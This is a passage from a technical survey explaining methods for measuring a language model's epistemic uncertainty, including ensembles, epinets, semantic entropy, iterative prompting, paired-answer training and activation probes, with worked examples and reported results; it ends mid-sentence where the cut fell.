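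Newer versions try to use fewer computing resources or improve the estimates. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes 1.2 times the computing resources of ordinary LoRA to train. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the adapter's $r$ components. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) makes the noise depend on the input. On predictions of an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than a trained LoRA ensemble's did.

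Samplawski and colleagues tested the established methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The sampling methods used ten draws, each requiring a full pass through the network. These methods had about the same peak memory use as a single model, because the passes can run one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids the ten passes but uses far more memory.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was often competitive. It fits a single number that makes all of a model's predictions more or less extreme. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, it matched BLoB and training-free Bayesianization on the usual uncertainty measures. The Bayesian methods outperformed ordinary fine-tuning when training data were scarce, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

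These comparisons mostly concern total uncertainty. Temperature scaling gives only one prediction per question, so its mutual-information term is always zero, and matching its calibration is little evidence of whether disagreement measures ignorance. A more relevant test had each method choose its own training examples, ten at a time. The sampling methods chose examples by the mutual-information term, and the single-prediction methods chose them by total entropy. After training, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave the right answers higher probability than the single-prediction methods did. This supports using disagreement, but the methods were also trained differently, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole gain.

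### Epistemic neural networks

An *epistemic neural network* has an extra random input, called the epistemic index $z$ in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021). Each value of $z$ selects one plausible version of the model. If the prediction for a question $x$ changes with $z$, the network lacks knowledge about that question. If the prediction is 50% for every $z$, the uncertainty is aleatoric. An ordinary ensemble of five models is a special case in which $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to 5 that picks a member.

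Osband and colleagues judge such networks by their joint predictions, which are predictions of several outcomes at once. As with two doctors' verdicts on an X-ray, a second label separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a network gives a 50% chance that a random person will call a drawing a rabbit and a 50% chance that they will call it a duck. For a truly ambiguous drawing, each of the four possible pairs of labels from two people has a probability of 25%. If the network has simply not learned what the drawing shows, the two matching pairs have a probability of 50% each. An epistemic neural network can express either case by averaging over $z$:

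$$P(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,p(y_1\mid x,z)\;p(y_2\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

To build one cheaply, Osband and colleagues attach a small network, the *epinet*, to an ordinary base network. The combined output is a score for each possible answer, which a standard formula converts into probabilities:

$$f(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{trained part}}+\underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{fixed random part}}$$

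Here $\phi(x)$ stands for features from inside the base network, such as the activations of its last hidden layer. The fixed part, called a prior network, has random weights. Training adjusts the other part so that the sum fits the data for every likely value of $z$.

Suppose the fixed part adds 1 to the score for "yes" on a yes-or-no question under one value of $z$ and subtracts 1 under another. If the training data cover the question, the trained part learns to cancel both changes, since either would make the predictions worse. On an unfamiliar question, it has not been trained to do so. If the base score is 0, the probability of "yes" is then 73% under the first value and 27% under the second, and the mutual-information term is 0.16 bits if the two values have equal weight.

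The amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the fixed part. If the fixed part added and subtracted 3 instead of 1, the mutual-information term for the same unfamiliar question would be 0.72 bits, even with the same training data. The scale reflects how uncertain the designer thinks the network should be before it sees any data, and Osband and colleagues consider a good choice of prior network essential.

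The fixed random part comes from the 2018 work on randomized priors, which gave each member of an ensemble its own prior network. Random starting weights alone may not be enough, because if a learning agent has never received a reward, all the members may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even for actions the agent has never tried. Separate prior networks make this accidental agreement unlikely. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the 2018 work proves that the method draws exact samples from the correct distribution over models if the training labels also receive random noise of the right size. No such proof exists for deep networks.

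Osband and colleagues tested the epinet mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added an epinet to a pretrained image classifier and compared the combined model with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained classifiers. The combined model gave better joint predictions than the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters in total than two classifiers. Adding the epinet hardly changed the quality of predictions about single images. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports similar savings in small decision-making tasks. Neither set of experiments shows how well an epinet would work on a large language model.

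The table gives approximate costs relative to one model.

| Method | Training | Storage | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5× | 5× | 5× |
| Ten low-rank adapters | Ten fine-tunings | Slightly above 1× | 10× |
| Bayesian low-rank adaptation, ten draws | One fine-tuning | Slightly above 1× | 10× |
| Epinet | One small added network | Below 2× | Slightly above 1× |

### Disagreement among small draft models

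Some systems speed up a large language model with a small *draft model*, which proposes several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of draft models to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty. The drafts are trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predictions.

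Write $q_k$ for the prediction of draft $k$, $\bar q$ for the average over $K$ drafts, and $p$ for the average prediction of plausible versions of the large model. The estimate has two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\|p)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\|\bar q)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\|p)}_{\text{distance from the large model}}$$

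The second part matters because the drafts may agree on a prediction that differs from the large model's. The method assumes that the drafts vary around $p$ as plausible versions of the large model would.

Park and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a large model with 8 billion parameters and six drafts with 3 billion each. The large model's true epistemic uncertainty is unknown, so they approximated it by adding random noise to the weights of three copies of the model and measuring how much the copies disagreed. Training the drafts on separate portions of the large model's answers reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.33 to 0.20.

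This training did not help to detect wrong answers. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The trained drafts scored 0.784, untrained drafts 0.785, and a method that runs three noisy copies of the large model 0.782. The trained drafts had learned to imitate the effects of noise that the researchers chose, and those effects may not resemble the gaps in the large model's knowledge.

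How much compute this method saves depends on the size of the drafts. Six drafts of 3 billion parameters plus one pass of the large model use 26 billion parameters, or 3.25 times a single pass, which is more than the three noisy copies need. With drafts of 1 billion parameters, the total is 14 billion, or 1.75 times a single pass, and the AUROC is 0.778. A system that already runs drafts for speed would need less additional compute.

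### Comparing answers across models

All these methods need access to a model's weights or token probabilities. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of answers. Its ensemble consists of five already trained models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

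One method is to sample several answers from each model and score how similar each pair is in meaning. The estimate of a model's epistemic uncertainty is the average similarity among its own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Suppose a model always names Lyon as a bishop's birthplace, while the others name other towns. The similarity among its own answers is 1, and if their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.2, the estimate is 0.8. If a user asks for a name for a cat, the model's answers may differ from each other as much as they differ from the other models' answers, which gives an estimate of about 0.

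Hamidieh and colleagues call the inconsistency of a model's own answers aleatoric uncertainty. Under the definitions used here, it can also be epistemic, since a model that has not learned the right town may name a different one each time. They add this inconsistency to the epistemic estimate to get a combined score, which is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and those of the other models.

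They tested the method on ten tasks that included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged which answers were correct. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Averaged over the five models, the combined score had a higher AUROC than inconsistency alone on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions in a conversation about a passage, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the method also raised the AUROC for two models whose weights are not public, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

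The epistemic estimate was most useful when a model gave nearly the same answer every time. Among the 5% of answers with the least inconsistency, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The combined score was best at ranking answers for rejection on all ten tasks. The epistemic estimate alone was worse than inconsistency on seven of them, perhaps partly because when every model's guesses vary widely, they differ from each other about as much as from the other models' guesses. The estimate is then low even though none of the models has the answer.

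Disagreement also measures ignorance poorly when many answers are good. Two models can write very different but equally accurate summaries of an article. Another problem is that the models may have learned different things. If only one of the five answers a question correctly, its estimated uncertainty is high because the other four are wrong. Across the tasks, the estimate detected errors better when the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72.

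### Ignorance without disagreement

Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement can fall to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains. In one version of Young's hidden-bit example, labels in the query region match the bit $J$ 90% of the time, and the training data give no information about $J$. The true mutual-information term is then 0.53 bits. An ensemble's disagreement would equal this value if half of its members predicted a 10% chance that the label is 1 and the other half predicted 90%.

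Ordinary training does not produce that ensemble. Suppose each network trains on many tasks of this kind, each with a new hidden bit $J$. A network that always predicted 90% would have a large loss whenever $J$ was 0, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 50%. As training continues, every member moves towards 50% and the disagreement disappears. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the epistemic uncertainty estimated from disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits.

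The theorem assumes that there is a single best predictor, that the networks can represent it, and that training reaches it from any starting point. Pretraining a language model is similar in some respects. If the training text does not give the bishop's birthplace, a model minimizes its loss by spreading probability over the plausible towns. Two ideally trained models with the same evidence would assign the same probabilities, so they would have high total uncertainty but no disagreement.

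Real language models do not fully meet these conditions, because they have limited capacity and their training stops before they become ideal predictors. The five models that Hamidieh and colleagues compared still contradicted each other often enough for the disagreement to be useful. But the theorem suggests that better training could reduce this disagreement without filling the gaps in the models' knowledge.

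### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers the opposite case, where many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. It applies to a linear model with more weights than training examples, trained on noise-free data until the fit is exact. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples cover. In all other directions the weights stay at their random starting values, which cause the members of the ensemble to disagree.

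Let $\alpha$ be the scale of the starting weights, and let $\tau$ be the scale of the weights that are plausible before any data arrive. Write $Px$ for the part of a question $x$ that lies in directions no training example covers. The variance of the ensemble's predictions and the correct variance are

$$\text{ensemble: } \alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$$

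The ensemble's estimate of ignorance is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Doubling the starting scale quadruples this estimate, even though the data are the same. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The median difference between formula and experiment was 1.9%.

Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not ignorance, which seems too strong here. Both formulas contain $\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so the ensemble still ranks questions in the right order, at least when prior uncertainty about the weights is equal in every direction. A developer could use that ranking to find the questions a model is most ignorant about, but would have to match $\alpha$ to $\tau$ first to learn how many bits of the total uncertainty are epistemic. The 2018 method of randomized priors tries to match them.

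Young places practical ensembles between the two cases, because developers stop training early and tune the starting scale. Adapters fine-tuned on a few hundred examples are probably closer to the linear case, since they have far more weights than examples. Pretraining on a huge amount of text is probably closer to the case where disagreement disappears. Neither theorem gives the size of the error for a particular language model.

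### Large models with much the same training data

Disagreement may also shrink because networks get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones inside it. If the predictions of 100 sub-networks vary independently by about 10 percentage points, their average varies by only about 1 point. Two large networks can then agree closely even if the sub-networks within each one disagree. Kirsch found this loss of disagreement in wider networks, including large image models, and recovered some of it by splitting large models into diverse sub-models. It is uncertain whether this also happens in language models.

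Different random starting weights may do little to make large models disagree. Park and colleagues found that when draft models differed only in their starting weights, they converged on the large model's average prediction and their disagreement nearly vanished. Training each draft model on different data preserved the disagreement. Pretraining several large models on different data would be very expensive, and models from different developers are only a partial substitute because much of their training text comes from the same public web.

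If a widely copied web page gives the wrong birthplace for the bishop, models from five companies may all repeat it with confidence. Adding more models trained on the same page would not help, but one trained on a correct source would disagree with the others. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when models have similar pretraining data or architectures. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

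## Measuring ignorance by asking one model repeatedly

An ensemble needs several models, but most people who use a language model have access to only one. They can instead ask it the same question many times, because sampling makes its answers vary. If the model gives a different birthplace for a medieval bishop each time, it probably hasn't learned where he was born. The main difficulty is recognizing that "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" are the same answer.

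### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Fewer than 20 are often enough.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A much smaller language model makes this judgement. It reads the question along with each answer, because "Lyon" on its own is not a claim.
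3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

With $x$ for the question, $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a group, this is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log_2 p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

Suppose ten samples about the bishop come out as follows.

| Sampled answer | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 3 | Lyon |
| "In Lyon" | 2 | Lyon |
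| "He was born in Lyon" | 1 | Lyon |
| "Dijon" | 2 | Dijon |
| "In Dijon" | 1 | Dijon |
| "Metz" | 1 | Metz |

If each sample has equal weight, the six wordings have an entropy of 2.45 bits. The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is only 1.30 bits. The remaining 1.15 bits come from the choice of words.

Kuhn and colleagues weight answers by the model's own probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Equal weights seem to work nearly as well. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) tested both weightings on programs written by an old OpenAI model, grouping programs that behaved identically. On easy problems, the correlation between semantic entropy and the share of tests passed was −0.56 with the model's probabilities and −0.51 with equal weights. Sampling still multiplies the computation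 needed for every question, which is one reason researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations.

Grouping is harder for long answers. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a model that is certain of an answer and can support it with many facts. Each response mentions different facts, so few responses entail each other, and semantic entropy is as high as if the model were guessing. Wang and Holmes suggest scoring how similar two responses are in the respects that matter for the task. In the bishop example, this might mean comparing only the towns.

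Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues chose not to use the mutual-information term because they wanted a method that works on existing models without special training. When a question has exactly one right answer, a fully informed model would have no uncertainty, so all of the semantic entropy is epistemic. But if a user asks a model ten times to suggest a name for a cat and gets ten different names, the semantic entropy is 3.32 bits even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every method it tested gave higher uncertainty scores when questions had several valid answers.

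### Errors that repeat

Low semantic entropy is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose the model learned from an inaccurate web page that the bishop came from Lyon, and now gives that answer 99% of the time. There is a 90% chance that all ten samples will be "Lyon", giving a semantic entropy of zero, just as for the capital of France. Taking more samples gives a more accurate estimate of the model's distribution, but the distribution itself is wrong. In an ensemble, one member might have learned the right town, whereas samples from a single model all come from the same weights, so they share its mistakes.

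Current models still make many such errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often the model would be right several times in a row.

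| Requirement | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96.9% |
| Right on all four tries at one question | 95.5% |
| Right on all 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 85.8% |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, though refusals to answer accounted for about four points of that drop.

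A model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong again. On average, the five best models failed a single try 3.1% of the time and would fail four tries in a row 2.2% of the time, so after one failure, the next three tries would also fail in about 70% of cases. If the wrong answers are identical, semantic entropy will be zero and give no sign of the error. If a model counts five mugs on one try and seven on the next, the disagreement will show that at least one answer is wrong.

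Changing the question slightly exposes many more errors. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question in a family of four similar ones only weakly predicts failing the others. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user who tested only one of those three would conclude that the model had the skill.

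Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, so these percentages are not error rates for easy questions in general. The changed questions in a family can have different right answers, so one can't pool the answers across a family to compute semantic entropy.

### Whether one answer changes the next

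Some methods try to isolate epistemic uncertainty using a single model. They test whether seeing one answer changes the model's prediction of another.

Suppose a model correctly treats a coin as fair. Learning that one toss came up heads should leave its prediction for the next toss at 50%. If a model is instead evenly split between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the prompt mentions that someone else answered "Sydney", its prediction may reasonably shift towards Sydney, because nothing it has learned favours Canberra. A model that had learned the capital would stay with Canberra. Both predictions start with 1 bit of total uncertainty, but only the one about the capital shifts.

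Two people's labels for the drawing of a rabbit or duck separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a model's own answers in a method called iterative prompting, which Sharma and David later adapted to programs. It samples several answers, adds each one to the original prompt, asks the question again, and groups the answers by meaning. Write $Q(a,b)$ for the probability that the model first answers $a$ and then, with $a$ in its prompt, answers $b$. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the overall distributions of the first and second answers. The score is the mutual information between the answers:

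$$I = \sum_{a,b} Q(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{Q(a,b)}{Q_1(a)\,Q_2(b)}$$

If seeing either city raises that city's probability from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.53 bits. For the fair coin, $Q(a,b)$ equals $Q_1(a)Q_2(b)$, so the score is zero.

The score comes with a guarantee. Suppose the true distribution of answers is $P$, and independent sources give answers that don't influence each other, so that the true probability of the pair is $P(a)P(b)$. The distance between the model's pairs and the true ones then splits into three parts:

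$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P\times P) = I + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_1\|P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_2\|P)$$

None of these parts can be negative, so the distance is at least $I$. A high score therefore proves that the model's predictions are far from the truth, but a low score doesn't prove that they are close to it. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 1 both times, $I$ is zero and the whole error is in the other two parts. Iterative prompting therefore misses confident mistakes, as semantic entropy does.

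A high score can also be misleading, because language models often repeat text from their prompts. Suppose a model correctly gives heads a 50% chance but raises this to 90% after reading that another toss was heads, and does the same for tails. The score is again 0.53 bits. The guarantee still holds, because the model's prediction for pairs of tosses is wrong. But there was nothing more to learn about the coin, and the score reflects only the model's tendency to repeat its prompt.

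Evidence that the method helps in practice is weak. Sharma and David found that it tracked the correctness of programs less closely than semantic entropy did, with a correlation of −0.22 on the easy problems, compared with −0.56 for semantic entropy. They suggest that this was because the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. However, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that mutual information also performs very poorly on ambiguous questions, which counts against this explanation.

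### Training a model on pairs of answers

Iterative prompting relies on an ordinary model to give a suggested answer the right weight as evidence. Johnson and colleagues instead train the model to do this. Their training data contain two independent answers to each question, such as labels from two people, and the model learns to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. Seeing the first answer helps the model predict the second only if it doesn't already know how people answer the question. The researchers compare this to a student copying from a neighbour, which an expert has no need to do.

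To assess an answer $y$, the trained model scores it twice. Write $p(y)$ for its probability as a first answer, and $p(y\mid y)$ for its probability as a second answer when the first was also $y$. The epistemic variance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big]$$

This formula follows from calibration on pairs. Take the questions that the model cannot tell apart, and let $q$ be the true probability of $y$ for each one. The average of $q$ must be $p(y)$. Two independent answers are both $y$ with probability $q^2$, so the average of $q^2$ must be $p(y)\,p(y\mid y)$. $V$ is therefore the average of $q^2$ minus the square of the average of $q$, which is the variance of $q$ across these questions.

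For a coin known to be fair, both probabilities are 0.5 and $V$ is zero. If the coin is instead drawn from a bag in which half the coins land heads 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, $p(y)$ is still 0.5, but seeing one head raises the probability that the same coin lands heads again to 0.905. This gives $V$ = 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.2025, the same as the epistemic variance for the forecaster without a barometer.

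Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, $V$ equals the average squared gap between its predicted probability and the true one. The gap is therefore $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ or more on at most 5% of questions. For example, when $V$ is 0.0005, at least 95% of the predicted probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones.

For whole sentences, the more useful quantity is the ratio $C(y) = p(y)/p(y\mid y)$. Suppose people who know digit 5641 of π answer in the form "That is [digit]" 20% of the time. A model that has learned that the digit is 7 gives "That is 7" a probability of 0.2 whether or not it has already been shown that answer, so $C$ is 1. A model that assigns all ten digits equal probability gives "That is 7" a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.2 after being shown it, so $C$ is 0.1. Having many possible wordings lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so it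 doesn't affect $C$.

The second guarantee limits the share of false answers, meaning those that the people in the training data would never give. If the model is calibrated on pairs, this share is at most 1 minus the average of $C$. If a system answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95, then at most 5% of its answers are false. In the π example, the ignorant model has a $C$ of 0.1, and nine out of ten of its guesses are false.

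Johnson and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained only on statements about the digits of π. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the bound. However, $C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more because the first answer was malformed.

They also compared the method with ensembles and epinets on images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so the true probabilities were roughly known. In the harder version, they scrambled part of each image. An ensemble of eight networks estimated the epistemic variance at 0.014 when the actual squared error was 0.148, and an epinet estimated it at 0.087 when the error was 0.163. A network trained on pairs came much closer, with an estimate of 0.134 and an error of 0.154. The eight networks in the ensemble had all failed to learn the same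 patterns, so their predictions were wrong in similar ways and varied little.

The results on images are the best evidence in this section that a single model can measure its own ignorance, but they depend on having two independent answers to every training question, which ordinary training text rarely provides. If two web pages copied the bishop's birthplace from a third, their answers are not independent, and a model trained on them would learn to answer "Lyon" with high confidence. The guarantees don't cover this case because they assume calibration against the true distribution of answers. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a miscalibrated model's estimates with a separate set of paired answers, but the answers in each pair must also be independent.

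### Rewording and clarifying the question

Another approach is to reword the question without changing its meaning. The right answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answers must come from the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count uncertainty caused by a prompt's wording as epistemic, because better wording can reduce it.

If one wording of the question about the bishop always produces "Lyon" and another always produces "Dijon", the semantic entropy is zero for each wording alone but 1 bit when the answers are pooled. Rewording can therefore reveal some errors that repetition misses, but not a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

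Input clarification (Hou et al., 2024) instead varies the question's meaning. A model writes several clarifications of an ambiguous question and answers each one. The method attributes the resulting fall in entropy to ambiguity and the remaining entropy to ignorance. In the Harry Potter film example, both amounts are 1 bit.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that this split can fail in two ways:

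- The model may give the same answer to questions that mean different things. If it has learned the film's release date in only one country, it might give that date for both. Ambiguity and ignorance then both come out as zero, although the question is ambiguous and one of the answers is wrong.
- The model may give different answers to clarifications that mean the same thing. The formula counts this as ambiguity, although it comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

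In the second failure, the model gives different answers to different versions of a question, which rewording methods treat as a sign of ignorance. The different answers could indicate ignorance or ambiguity, depending on whether the versions have the same meaning. A method therefore has to compare the meanings before it looks at any answers. Nahum and colleagues group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, without answering the clarified questions. On three sets of questions, this detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that use answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Both scores are fairly close to chance. Even after perfect clarification, the remaining entropy is not all ignorance if the question has several good answers.

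### Imagining more examples

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). A user might list the lengths and species of 20 fish and then ask for the species of another. The epistemic part of the model's uncertainty is the part that more examples would remove. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by having the model generate those extra examples.

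The method adds extra questions to the prompt, such as what species a 35 cm fish is, and samples the model's own answers to them. It then measures the entropy of the prediction for the original fish, averaged over many sets of sampled answers. On average, a few extra examples cannot reduce this entropy more than full knowledge of the task would, so the averaged entropy is at least as large as the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total uncertainty gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

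The learner with a uniform prior over its coin's bias shows how close these bounds come. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits are epistemic. One imagined toss moves the forecast to 2/3 or 1/3, either of which has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the epistemic estimate is 0.08 bits. Ten imagined tosses raise it to 0.22 bits. Although imagined tosses add no facts about the coin, these estimates measure how much the learner expects to learn from real ones.

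Any choice of extra questions gives a valid bound, so Jayasekera and colleagues search for the questions that leave the least entropy. A poor choice makes the estimate of ignorance too low but never too high.

This reasoning requires the model to treat its examples as a consistent learner would, so their order must not affect its predictions. If order has no effect, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that the model predicts as if it were averaging over a collection of plausible models, even though nobody can list them. Real language models respond to the order of examples, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples several times and average the predictions. They also reject extra questions that change the model's average prediction, since imagined answers should not shift that average. With these steps the condition holds only approximately, so the bounds are approximate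 too.

Wang and Holmes point out that pair prediction corresponds to imagining a single extra example with the same question as the original. They also argue that the loosest bounds can be the relevant ones. If a user can obtain only ten more real examples, the uncertainty remaining after those ten is irreducible for that user, and an estimate based on ten imagined examples measures what the user could learn.

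## Reading ignorance from a model's internal state

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation and uses only the model's output text. The model's internal activations may contain additional information about whether it has learned the answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to find that information.

### What a probe computes

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the activations $h$ from one layer at one token, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

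$$P(\text{label}=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

To train it, researchers run the model on many questions, store the activations and attach a yes-or-no label to each question. A standard fitting procedure then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the labels. The language model stays unchanged.

If a layer produces 4,096 activations per token, the probe has 4,097 parameters and needs about 4,000 multiplications. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token, so the probe adds almost no computation. Producing the labels takes the most work, but it happens only once, before anyone uses the probe. A probe requires access to the activations, so someone who can see only a model's text can't use one.

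A probe's labels determine what it measures. Researchers have mainly trained probes to predict whether the model's answer will be right, whether its sampled answers will differ in meaning, or whether a much larger model would be confident at the same point in the text.

### Predicting mistakes and inconsistent answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the training target. They trained the whole model along with an added output. Later researchers have used the same kind of label to train probes on models they left unchanged.

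The table gives the AUROC of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, for separating questions it could usually answer from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Grade-school mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

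Training on trivia alone generalized well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks, and mostly too low.

A classifier like this could do well just by recognizing questions that are hard for every model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average prediction was 46% and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the second averaged 48% and the first 41%. The predictions therefore contain some information specific to each model, but the gaps of 5 and 7 points are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of the predictions' accuracy.

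Labels based on correctness require someone to know the right answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead. They sampled ten answers to each training question, divided the questions into those with high and low semantic entropy, and fitted a linear probe to activations from a single answer. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. The probes did nearly as well with activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

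The top scores are partly misleading because they came from biomedical questions, many of which had yes-or-no answers. With only two possible answers, such questions tend to have low semantic entropy, so a probe could score well by recognizing the type of question. A second experiment is better evidence. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, one model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell by almost three-quarters. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

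Kossen and colleagues also used their semantic entropy probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar kinds of questions, these probes did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On unfamiliar kinds, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. One possible reason is that a probe trained on correctness learns which subjects a model is weak in, which doesn't help with new subjects. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers and, like sampling, they miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

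Neither kind of label separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a model whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads or tails, or whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, and the model gives each answer half the time. The table shows the labels for these two questions and for a request for a cat's name that produces ten different names.

| Question | Share of right answers | Semantic entropy | Would a larger model be confident? |
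|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of a fair coin | 50% | 1 bit | No |
| Meaning of *kichwa* | 50% | 1 bit | Yes, if it has learned Swahili |
| A name for a cat | 100% | 3.32 bits | No |

A probe that perfectly predicted the share of right answers would rate the cat request as easy but give the coin and the Swahili word the same score. A perfect semantic entropy probe would also score those two the same, and would give its highest score to the cat request. Only the labels from a larger model distinguish the Swahili word, which the smaller model doesn't know, from the other two.

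### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes on labels of this third kind. One of their examples is a text that begins "Vänern is the largest lake in". A small model may be uncertain about the next word, but that word is almost fixed, and a larger model is more likely to have learned it. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so a larger model will be uncertain too.

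Their main experiments paired a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters with LLaMA models of 30 and 65 billion. They used Wikipedia articles created after these models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorized an article would be confident about every word of it. They chose and labelled tokens as follows:

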